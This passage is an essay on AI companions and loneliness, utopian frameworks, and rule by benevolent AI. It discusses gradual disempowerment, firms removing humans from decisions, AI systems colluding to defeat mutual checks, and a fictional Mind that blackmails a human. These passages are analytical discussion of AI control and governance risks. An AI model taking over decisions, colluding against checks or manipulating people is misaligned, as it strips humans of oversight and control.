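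Longer trials have mostly been less encouraging. According to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers there assigned 296 new students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods more than writing the diary did, but was no better at reducing their loneliness.

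The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce you to their friends.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice, and assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, people were on average very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those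 who could talk about anything.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, so someone whose best friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have chatted more because she was lonely.

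### Wanting more and liking less

Perhaps these chatbots weren't warm enough. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adjusting a language model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. The eager versions told jokes, claimed feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the others were cool and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

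The warmer versions of the AI did no more for people's emotional or social health than the cooler ones. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew more attached to them, and were sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in future. Across all versions, Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more but liking it less over the month.

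People felt less understood as the weeks went by, which makes missing the chatbot more a concern in a way that missing a friend more would not be. Developers often train chatbots on what people prefer in a single conversation, which is when the warm versions do best. Kirk and colleagues examined 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones more often behaved as if they wanted a relationship.

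*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the largest experiment, published as a working paper by the research network CESifo. Half of the 12,365 French adults in the experiment had personal conversations with a chatbot over 28 days, and the others carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The researchers had asked them to talk to the chatbot, so people who seek out a chatbot companion may react differently.

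*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers artificial friends, partners and fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak, and the survey measured chatbot use and human company at the same time, so it can't show whether chatbots led people to see others less or people who already saw others less turned to chatbots.

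*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a more encouraging result. Students with an AI well-being app became less lonely over a term than students without it, but the difference was only about 0.03 standard deviations, much too small for any one student to notice.

### Someone who needs a lift home

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A chat with a machine can relieve loneliness for an evening, as a chat with a stranger can. Over several weeks, the effect depends on how the person would otherwise have spent the time. The French volunteers had friends and families to eat with, so an hour with a chatbot could easily replace an hour with them.

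An AI companion also demands less than a friend does. It is available at any hour, has no problems of its own to discuss, and can be ignored without being hurt. People who get used to this may become less patient with friends who need more from them. If the companion also agrees with everything they say, they may become worse at accepting correction. These concerns are reasonable but not yet established, because most of the trials lasted a month or less.

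The chatbot's lack of needs may matter more. In the Canadian trial, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told UBC that people who talk to a chatbot "never have the chance to give something back". This fits the benefit that pensioners and volunteers seem to get from being useful. Leila sometimes needs a lift too, and Ruth would feel less like a friend if she never gave her one.

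Some people, though, don't have the option of talking to a friend instead of an AI companion. A man of 84 who can't leave his flat and has outlived his friends isn't helped by the finding that students do better with other students. Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, thinks companions could be valuable for more isolated people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The result is hopeful but weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because loneliness also fell among the people who only answered De Freitas's questions.

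Isolated people may also run the greatest risk. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among people who already have little support. The old man has no friends, but his daughter might start visiting every other Sunday instead of every Sunday because he seems so much happier, and he might tell her not to worry. Researchers who survey only the chatbot's users could miss this because the daughter is the one who decides to visit less.

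On this evidence, it makes sense to offer a companion to someone who would otherwise have nobody, and to be wary of one that fills the evenings of someone who has friends. A good companion might remind Ruth to ring Leila, but it would be unpleasant to have a machine decide how much human company you need. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) counts close relationships as part of flourishing but warns that an AI which promotes flourishing can become paternalistic. It proposes letting users choose the AI's goals. Ruth could then tell her companion to stop after half an hour, and the company that sells it would have to accept her using it less.

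### If the companion had feelings

These arguments assume that the companion feels nothing. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that a chatbot can't create a meaningful sense of connection because "there's nothing there". If a future companion did have experiences, that objection would fail. It could enjoy Ruth's company, be hurt when she forgot it, and perhaps need something from her. They might have a shared history that mattered to both of them. Replacing the companion with a newer model would look much more like swapping Leila for Priya.

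It wouldn't follow that Ruth and the companion were friends. Leila's affection is valuable partly because she could have spent those twenty years with somebody else. A company might have designed the companion to adore whoever paid for it and made it unable to leave. If it could suffer, Ruth might owe it more than she owes a program, but the relationship could be more like keeping a servant than having a friend. The companion's inability to leave seems worse than its built-in fondness. People don't choose what they are born liking either, and parents hope their children will love them, so a built-in fondness may not rule out friendship.

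Ruth could not settle the matter by talking to it either. After a month with the warmer chatbots in the British trial, people were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. The researchers had changed the chatbot's manner and found no new evidence about whether it had feelings. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so it remains open whether a companion could ever be a friend in the full sense.

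### The wife on another planet

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a married man named Stephen wakes in a strange place and meets a beautiful, clever and affectionate woman whom a superintelligence has made to suit him. It has sent men to one planet and women to another because it expects both to be happier with partners made for them than they were with each other. Stephen has lost his family, and his wife, Helen, will have an ideal man of her own.

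The story shows what might go wrong if people built a superintelligence with almost the right goals. Its picture of human relationships is narrow, since Stephen doesn't mention any colleagues or friends and the arrangement ignores anyone who isn't attracted to the opposite sex. But it is a hard case for anyone who thinks relationships matter only for their benefits. If the machine is right, Stephen and Helen will both be happier than before after some months of grief. Their new partners are real and present, so nobody is in an experience machine. A hedonist would then have to say that their lives had improved.

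On Kolodny's view, Stephen and Helen have lost something that their later happiness doesn't replace, because Stephen had a reason to care about Helen that could not apply to anyone else, however lovable. A defender of the machine could point out that people leave marriages for someone who suits them better, and that we don't always think they were wrong. But those people have usually found something missing in their marriage, whereas Stephen hadn't and wanted to go home.

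Most readers will object that the machine never asked permission. Suppose it had asked, and had left everyone on Earth. Many people would turn the offer down, as many of De Brigard's students turned down the experience machine. But the offer could come gradually. Stephen could start by talking to a companion for twenty minutes after dinner, and Helen could start because he was busy. The companions might improve every year while the marriage stayed much the same. Ten years later, Stephen and Helen could be near strangers living in the same house, even though each had chosen every step.

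Helen can't prevent this by herself, since a marriage needs both of them. The same would be true of a whole town. If most people in Leeds spent their Friday evenings with AI companions, Ruth could refuse to have one and still find nobody free to go out with.

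## Freedom to choose a life and a say in collective decisions

If Ruth wanted company on Fridays, she could use her freedom to choose her own way of life and move to a town where everyone had agreed to do without AI companions. She could also use her share of control over her society by staying in Leeds and campaigning for the city to restrict them. A person can have one without the other. A voter may belong to a religion that the majority bans, and a tourist can do much as he pleases in a country where he has no vote.

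AI could greatly increase people's freedom to choose how they live, since someone with a secure income can leave a bad job, town or marriage. It could also reduce their say in collective decisions if machines come to make most of those decisions.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick discussed the freedom to choose a life in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and a few dozen others, and thought no one kind of life was best for all of them. People differ in temperament and in the trade-offs they would make, and no village can be both lively and silent. Nozick therefore proposed a framework for utopia in which people form, join and leave communities as they choose, and nobody imposes a single way of life.

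Communities can be as strict as their members like, so long as nobody has to join and anybody can leave. Nuns can give up their property, for example, and a town can ban AI companions. People may try to persuade the whole world to live as they do, but they may not force anyone to.

Nozick also expected communities to treat their members well if members were free to leave. He asked readers to suppose that anyone could create a world by imagining it, and that its inhabitants could imagine other worlds and move to them. A queen who treated her subjects badly would soon lose them to a similar world without her.

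Nozick compared choosing among communities to a market, in which communities compete for members because members contribute something. Suppose Ruth's arrival would make either of two villages £30,000 a year better off. If one offers her £20,000 of that, the other can still gain by offering her £25,000. The bidding stops when she gets nearly the whole £30,000, because a village that offered more than that would be better off without her.

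If machines produce everything, Ruth's arrival may add nothing the village needs, and might even make it worse off because she would take up a house and a place by the lake. Nozick called worlds that people could not leave "east-berlins", after the city where a government built a wall in 1961 to stop its people, many of them skilled workers, from going west. A government that needed nobody's work would have less reason to build such a wall. It might be glad to see Ruth leave, but she might struggle to find anywhere that would accept her.

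If every adult received a basic income, Ruth could still bring money to a village that taxed its residents, so the village would gain from having her. But her bargaining power would then depend on whoever paid the income. Nozick's market in communities would also need the kind of redistribution he opposed, since he thought it unjust to tax some people to support others.

She could also offer her company. A choir needs altos, and children need other children, so people who want human company would still have a reason to compete for members. This would help sociable people most. A village may once have put up with a bad-tempered man because he could mend roofs. If a robot could mend them better, he would have nothing to bargain with and would need a guaranteed place somewhere.

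### Four doors and an archipelago

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* describes an arrangement that guarantees everyone a place. People start in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a separate small world. The first world is like today's, but without disease, hunger, violence and a few other things that hardly anyone would miss. The second offers constant pleasure. In the third, everyone is comfortable without having to work, and people compete to create art, games and science far more ambitious than ours. They still get jealous and argue about taste. The fourth is like the third, except that nearly everyone has become much calmer through meditation and similar practices.

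Karnofsky imagines a future in which people can choose between four worlds, and anyone can design another and add a door to it. He found in a survey that no description of a utopia scored as high as 4 out of 5, and he doesn't find any of his four worlds satisfying on its own. But he finds the choice between them fairly plausible and satisfying.

Each person also chooses a rule for when they can choose again. Ruth could decide to remember the waiting room and return to it whenever she silently recites a code. Or she could forget it and return after ten years, free to resume her old life or try another door. Karnofsky supposes that people live long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, or roughly 500 years in total.

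Someone might choose to forget the exit because a marriage or an ambition feels more serious when there is no obvious way out. But suppose Ruth forgets it, and after two years her life becomes miserable. In Karnofsky's scheme, people who remember the exit can't reliably convince those who chose to forget it that it exists, so her friends may be unable to help. Her choice lasts another eight years, though she would reverse it now if she knew she had made it. An emergency exit for people in great distress would solve this, but somebody would have to watch everyone closely enough to know when to open it.

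Karnofsky refers readers to "Archipelago", a thought experiment from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines a wizard who hands out maps of undiscovered islands and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives could settle one island and radical atheists another, instead of fighting over the laws of a shared country. A central government would prevent wars between the islands, deal with pollution that crosses the water, and protect everyone's right to leave.

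### Children, friends and neighbours

All three arrangements work best for adults who have chosen where to live, but children have not made that choice. Nozick thought children must somehow learn what other communities offer, but a strict community might not want its teenagers to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander would have the central government make sure that children hear about the other islands. Some parents would call that an attack on their way of life, and their objection has some merit, but children have a stronger claim to know how else they could live.

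Karnofsky's citizens all start in the waiting room, so he doesn't say what happens to a child born behind a door. If both her parents have chosen to forget the exit, nobody at home can tell her about it. One remedy is to bring everyone to the waiting room at eighteen, but that would give her a real choice only if her upbringing had left her able to imagine another life.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, in which a state uses sufficiently advanced AI to create people whose values suit it from the start, so that they never want to leave. Counting departures would not distinguish this state from one that everybody loved. When people are free to leave, their staying is good evidence that a community treats them well only if the community has not shaped them to stay.

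Abundance would remove much of the financial cost of leaving a community, but members might still have to leave people they love behind. Ruth could replace her furniture anywhere, but she could take Leila with her only if Leila wanted to come. Reciting the code to leave takes a few seconds, but Ruth might lose everyone she loves there. A community can therefore treat long-standing members rather badly before they go. The threat of leaving protects a newcomer better than it protects someone who has lived there for thirty years.

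In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality may move their children to private schools, and the state school loses the people most likely to improve it. Easy exit could weaken whole communities in the same way, because those who stayed would have fewer articulate neighbours to object on their behalf.

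Communities can also harm people who never joined them. Karnofsky mostly avoids this problem by keeping his worlds separate, but villages and islands share air and water. If advanced AI were cheap, a community of two hundred people might be able to make a dangerous virus. Nozick and Alexander both rely on a central authority to stop attacks, but to prevent this one, the authority would have to inspect laboratories on the islands, and people moved there to be left alone.

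Ideas are harder to police than viruses. Ramsahoye worries that one community could use AI to write propaganda suited to each person's psychology, and spread its culture until no others were left. The table sets out four possible futures, which depend on how well communities keep their own culture and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
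| **Communities keep their culture** | Each community shuts itself off, and its members can't leave | Many cultures survive and people move freely, with some protection against takeover |
| **Communities lose their culture** | Culture stagnates, and nobody can start a new community | One culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye prefers the future with distinct cultures and open borders. It may be hard to maintain, because a border that blocks propaganda can also stop people from leaving. A filter that blocks a neighbour's lies can also block news that the neighbour's schools are better. Even if every closed community were pleasant to live in, people couldn't move between them, and communities would learn little from one another's successes. The scheme doesn't show how likely any of these futures is, but it shows why someone would have to decide which messages count as attacks.

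### Who runs the waiting room?

Whoever makes that decision has power over every community. Ruth can leave the world behind the third door only if someone keeps the waiting room open, so her freedom to choose a life depends on who controls the framework and whether she has any say in it. Ramsahoye suggests giving this role to an online "moral parliament" in which AI systems would represent different cultures. That might protect a small culture from a large one, but a woman who disagreed with her own culture would still need someone to represent her.

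A simpler answer is to let a wise AI run everything. Suppose it sets taxes, manages the hospitals in Leeds, settles disputes and keeps the buses on time. It never takes a bribe, and it explains its decisions for as long as Ruth wants to listen. In exchange, she gives up her vote, which is one among tens of millions and has never decided a general election. Human governments have starved and murdered millions of their own citizens, so she might reasonably think this a good trade.

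Some people who build AI already seem to accept the prospect of being ruled by it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but we can't tell from her account how common the view is. The employee was also comparing AI rule with extinction, and almost any government would seem better than that.

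John Stuart Mill considered a human version of this bargain in 1861. Many people said that despotism would be the best form of government if only the despot were sure to be good. Mill expected that most people under such a ruler would not bother to form opinions about public affairs, since their opinions would change nothing, and that their minds and their concern for others would shrink. A wise AI might notice this and encourage citizens to debate. But if it then did what it had already planned, it would be misleading them into thinking that their debates affected its decisions.

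### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different objection, which applies even if everyone under the AI stays thoughtful and public-spirited. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defended freedom as non-domination, whereas many people think of freedom as non-interference, which means that nobody stops you from doing what you want. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer to them. A slave with a kind master may go for years without being given an order or beaten, but he is still unfree because he can do what he likes only as long as his master allows it.

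Pettit's later example is Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she wants. But the law and customs of the 1870s let him forbid it whenever he chooses, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit suggests testing whether people are free in this sense by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Ruth could probably pass this test with the manager of the dental surgery, at least if she had a basic income, but it is hard to see how she could pass it with a superintelligence that no one could overrule.

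Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the AI is certain never to bully Ruth, its ability to do so does not make her less free. Pettit answers that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master until the master left him alone, which seems the opposite of freedom. This is a good answer about human masters, whose moods change, but it is less convincing about an AI that needs no flattery and whose character never varies. Whether people would still lack something under such an AI depends largely on the value of governing oneself for its own sake.

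Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of Ruth's fellow citizens could always combine to take away her freedom, so if the mere power to interfere makes someone unfree, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's view probably has to treat freedom as a matter of degree. Ruth has some protection against a mob because thousands of people would have to agree to act together. She would not have that protection against a single AI in charge of the police, the courts and the food supply, because it could act without anyone's agreement.

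People could reduce their dependence on the AI by keeping the power to dismiss it. They might not understand its work well enough to judge it, but a patient who knows no surgery can still dismiss a surgeon after asking another surgeon's opinion. Several independent AI systems could check each other in a similar way, unless they shared the same faults or colluded. Engineers might instead try to build an AI that was incapable of abusing its position, which would make it more like a constitution than a master. Citizens can amend a constitution, however, and if nobody could amend the AI, people three centuries from now would live by values that a few engineers had chosen.

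### Two views of the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are the best-known picture of life under kind, superintelligent machines. These machines, called Minds, run the ships and artificial worlds of the Culture, a society of humans and AIs spread across the galaxy. Nobody needs money or a job, people can change sex at will, and most live for several centuries. Citizens can vote on some matters and can leave the Culture, and one faction breaks away when the rest goes to war.

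Banks called the Culture his "secular heaven" and said he would love to live there, but he gave its critics good arguments. The hero of the first Culture novel fights against it because he thinks machines have taken over from living things. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, a brilliant human game player, travels to a cruel empire and helps bring it down by competing in its great tournament. His effort makes a difference, as few efforts would in Bostrom's deep utopia. But he goes because a machine has blackmailed him, and he learns only afterwards how much of his adventure the Minds had planned.

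Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the Culture in a 2008 essay, *Amputation of Destiny*. He argued that its main characters are the Minds rather than the people, and that humanity has lost the future it might have made for itself. He would prefer people to grow more capable over a long time, with help from an AI that was not a person and did not replace them as the main characters.

Most people have never shaped history, and they don't seem to mind much. A nurse in Leeds has no more influence over the fate of humanity than a citizen of the Culture has, but other people made the laws she lives under and could change them, and her daughter could become prime minister. Someone who cares mainly about everyday life will probably side with Banks, while someone who cares about what humanity does as a whole will find Yudkowsky more persuasive. Pettit's objection applies to both views, since the Culture's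 citizens could lose their pleasant lives if the Minds decided to treat them differently.

### Institutions that need people

The people of the Culture are lucky that the Minds are fond of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, but also because these institutions need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need writers and audiences.

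If AI took over these roles one at a time, each institution would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Changes in one institution could also speed up changes in another. A firm that had grown rich by replacing its staff could fund lobbying against taxes and media that made those taxes unpopular. This could happen without anyone intending it, and by the time most people objected, they might no longer have anything institutions needed that they could withhold.

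In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives a similar account, which he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and decide its investments better than any human competitor, even one who uses AI. If people only slow the firm down, its owners and managers have a strong incentive to stop interfering. When every firm does the same, the market may eventually serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

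Ball leaves open what would happen next. Machines that valued humans highly might share their wealth, or a few people might end up with nearly all the power, or nobody might have much. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged his audience not to accept the end of human primacy. He said people in the industry agree about it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

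His story about the firm shows that one company can't keep humans in charge if its rivals don't. It doesn't show that humans will inevitably lose control. A law could require every company in a country to leave certain decisions to people, just as a law can give every warehouse worker a longer break. But countries compete too, and a government might fear that such a law would make its companies lose the market to foreign firms.

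Political scientists have studied whether governments become less democratic when oil revenue makes them less dependent on their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, perhaps because a ruler who doesn't need taxes can ignore taxpayers. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. However, Norway's government has always needed its citizens' work, for example as teachers and police officers.

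Another reason for doubt is that people can keep political power after employers stop needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in rich countries look after them fairly well because they vote. But elections also need someone to enforce the result, and pensioners' votes count for more when the soldiers are their grandchildren. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government with automated police and soldiers would not face that kind of refusal.

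AI might also give citizens more political power. An AI adviser loyal to a citizen could read every bill before Parliament and warn her about the ones that threatened her interests, so she would no longer lose out to lobbyists merely because they had more time. This would help a great deal if people lose control through inattention, but less if everyone could see what was happening and each firm or country still felt it had to keep up with the others. The advisers would then have to help their owners reach and enforce agreements, which is much harder than helping a group of strangers agree on a paragraph about the voting age.

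### Piper and Hanania

In November 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper and the writer Richard Hanania disagreed about how much people can reasonably ask of a future that AI has made rich. In her essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, Piper supposed that AI goes well and makes the world a hundred or even a thousand times richer. She thought the future that people in the AI field describe would still offer "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". In her view, AI as powerful as researchers expect should let us build a world we are eager to live in, rather than one we unhappily accept.

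In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) called Piper a good journalist but found her essay annoying, and told readers to "stop demanding the impossible".

His title is true in one sense. Nobody planned the industrial revolution or voted on it, and hardly anyone alive in 1800 could have predicted its results. If control means that humanity chooses its future the way Ruth chooses a holiday, people have never had control and so can't lose it to AI.

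They have had influence, though. Workers went on strike for shorter hours, campaigners won women the vote, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Piper's hope requires only this kind of influence. A future worth looking forward to may be possible even though a detailed plan that everyone must follow clearly is not.

Ordinary people became far richer and healthier over two centuries in which nobody was in control. That history is less reassuring if Kulveit and his co-authors are right that it happened partly because factories needed workers who could read and armies needed fit recruits. Ruth has never had much say in how Leeds is run, but the city has provided buses partly because it has needed people like her to get to work.

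## Why a good future is hard to describe

Piper asked for a future that people would be eager to live in. Writers have tried to describe one for centuries, but few have imagined a place readers would want to move to.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Karnofsky described his search for better attempts to describe utopia. He hoped to find social scientists debating where society should go in the long run, but the only academic field he found was a branch of literary criticism. Much of the talk at its annual conference was about dystopias, and many of the people he asked said they had come because it was close by.

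A good future could be possible even if it is hard to put into words, just as coffee has a taste that most people can't describe. People could also find a good future easy to describe and still struggle to agree on it.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a small community run on scientific principles. Its members work about four hours a day, and those who take the less pleasant jobs get extra free time. Everyone has plenty of food and sleep, and spends the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis.

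Karnofsky accepts that these things would each improve life for most people. Yet when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis, and feels a vague pressure not to complain. The picture gets worse with further details, such as that the community raises its children collectively, disapproves of people thanking each other personally, and has counsellors who help members follow its code of conduct. He thinks nearly any utopia will sound dull, homogeneous and alien if its author describes it in enough detail.

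Utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get satisfaction from dealing with difficulties, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. When people think about their week, they often think about what they are hoping for and what they are nervous about, so a world with nothing to be nervous about is hard to imagine living in.

Fictional utopias sound homogeneous because a book has room for only a few ways of life, and each will suit only some readers. Asked about utopia in Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram more or less described his present life, which he spends creating things and figuring things out. That would suit Wolfram, but if everyone in a novel lived like him, readers would suspect that the government required it.

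Descriptions of a good future sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, and an imagined world leaves most of them out. People also prefer to change things one step at a time. A reader commenting on *What if AI development goes well*, an essay about ideal institutions for governing AI, suggested trying to explain the present to an educated person from medieval Europe. She would want to know how anyone kept order without a king chosen by God, and why a society that lives by lending money at interest had not been punished with floods and plagues. Karnofsky thinks our world would have sounded like a dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, although it is probably much better than theirs.

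His reading of *Walden Two* is weaker evidence than it looks, because he quotes Wikipedia's summary instead of the novel. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* would also make Jane Austen's England sound fairly dull and homogeneous. But people who have read whole utopian novels make similar complaints, so summaries can't be the only problem.

Aldous Huxley deliberately used the same three qualities in *Brave New World* (1932), which is set in a rich and peaceful society that many of its citizens loudly praise. The state produces and raises all the children. Nobody is supposed to form a lasting couple, and one young man remembers with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. An outsider, the Savage, tells one of the society's rulers that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom instead of comfort. When the ruler replies that this means claiming the right to be unhappy,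 and also to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat, the Savage says he claims them all.

The scene is powerful because it offers only two packages, but people in rich countries have already got rid of typhoid and kept poetry. Similarly, Karnofsky points out that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but nobody forces the others to give up monogamy. He thinks many changes sound bad when we imagine everybody making them at once, and turn out better when people can choose for themselves.

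An author could avoid all three problems by leaving out daily life and promising only that people will be free to choose, as Nozick did. Karnofsky objects that such a world is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling. But a concrete description puts readers off. The most familiar one is probably of flying cars, robots and cities where nothing goes wrong. Chandler and Veeraraghavan, in *Messy Utopias*, trace this picture to the 1970s and find it hard to imagine whom it would appeal to.

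### A survey of utopias

Karnofsky also asked several hundred people, recruited for an online survey through Positly, to rate various utopias, some from books and some he wrote himself. None of the full descriptions averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Individual features scored much higher, and three averaged at least 4.5: "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender".

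Karnofsky's respondents gave their highest scores to a description of a world built around freedom. People can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and choose their own activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. The result surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing, and a utopia he had written around government scored very poorly.

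*What if AI development goes well* treats the result as confirming that people dislike utopias with no room for different ways of life. One paragraph is weak evidence for this, because it also says that everyone in this world feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Respondents may have been rating the friendships highly. But a version that left out the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so the freedom probably had some effect.

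The low averages are also hard to interpret. If a description averages 3.5, everyone may have found it fairly good, or half the respondents may have given it 5 and half 2. In the second case, half would have found a utopia they loved. Respondents were also rating a few lines of prose, so a better writer might have got a higher score for the same world.

The high scores for single properties have a different weakness, which is that people can agree to them without giving anything up. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on American opinion, warns that ordinary polls find near-universal support for things like child safety, which does little to inform policy. Its own survey asked people what they were willing to give up. Someone who gives "there is no violent conflict" full marks might score it lower if it required a police camera in every home.

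The survey shows that people agree more readily about what to get rid of than about how to live afterwards, at least when nobody mentions the trade-offs. The range of ideals may still be limited. When psychologists asked people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States about their ideal societies, most answers fell into four types: modern and green, primitive, futuristic, and religious. But people who want a primitive society and people who want a futuristic one could hardly both get their way in the same town.

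### From no cancer to constant pleasure

Karnofsky responded to the dilemma by describing a range of utopias, from the most cautious to the most radical, and letting readers look for a point they liked. At the cautious end, everything is as it is today except that cancer does not exist. Almost everyone would accept that world, but few would call it a utopia. Readers can then remove other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger and violence.

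At the radical end, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, and nothing else about the present needs to survive. Karnofsky includes this to mark the limit and doesn't expect it to appeal to many people. Worlds closer to this end are less familiar, with fewer of the present world's faults and fewer of the things we would miss.

One of the points in between is the world behind the third of his four doors, where people make far more ambitious art, games and science than they can now. In one of his examples, people call an entire simulation a song and review it as one. The listener lives through about fifty years of a fictional woman's life. She falls in love at around 25 and marries. At about 50, her marriage slowly and painfully ends. The simulation stops soon after the divorce, when she has wandered into a bar where a band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly.

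Somebody has to look after a song like that, so Ruth could have a job much like her present one, taking bookings and dealing with complaints from people who got the divorce but missed the music. A more famous artist might hire her away if she was good at it. If nobody wanted her help, she would be disappointed but still comfortable. She could also just enjoy other people's work, or try to make her own and find that the critics hated it. Popular artists would be richer than she was, and her friends would still argue about which songs were good.

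This avoids the worst dullness, since people can fail, and it leaves room for many tastes. But a twenty-five-year marriage that exists to set up a song is quite alien, so even a future chosen for its familiarity has strange parts. Karnofsky expects some readers to complain that such work is less meaningful than saving lives. He replies that most people don't save lives now, and that those who do seem no happier or more fulfilled. He offers no data for the second claim, and ambulance workers might disagree with it.

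In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky suggests television programmes that give some idea of this world, including *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*. Their plots depend on competition and relationships, with little violence or poverty. He admits that treating them as utopias takes some mental gymnastics. Still, millions of people have cared about the outcome of a baking contest, so a story can be gripping without war.

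### Happiness as relief

George Orwell, writing as "John Freeman" in the magazine *Tribune* in December 1943, argued instead that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they are poor and for once have enough to eat, so the scene wouldn't work if they had goose every day. (Karnofsky cites the essay but dates it to 1948.)

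Orwell thought ideas of paradise change because people can only describe happiness by contrast with the lives they have. When most people were poor and overworked, they imagined heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant fresh meat, milk and green vegetables after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He thought they were trying to make permanent something that was valuable because it was temporary.

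Orwell also noticed, long before Karnofsky's survey, that people can want every feature of a utopia without wanting the utopia itself. H. G. Wells's utopias had abolished war, poverty, dirt and disease, which everyone wanted to abolish, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in them.

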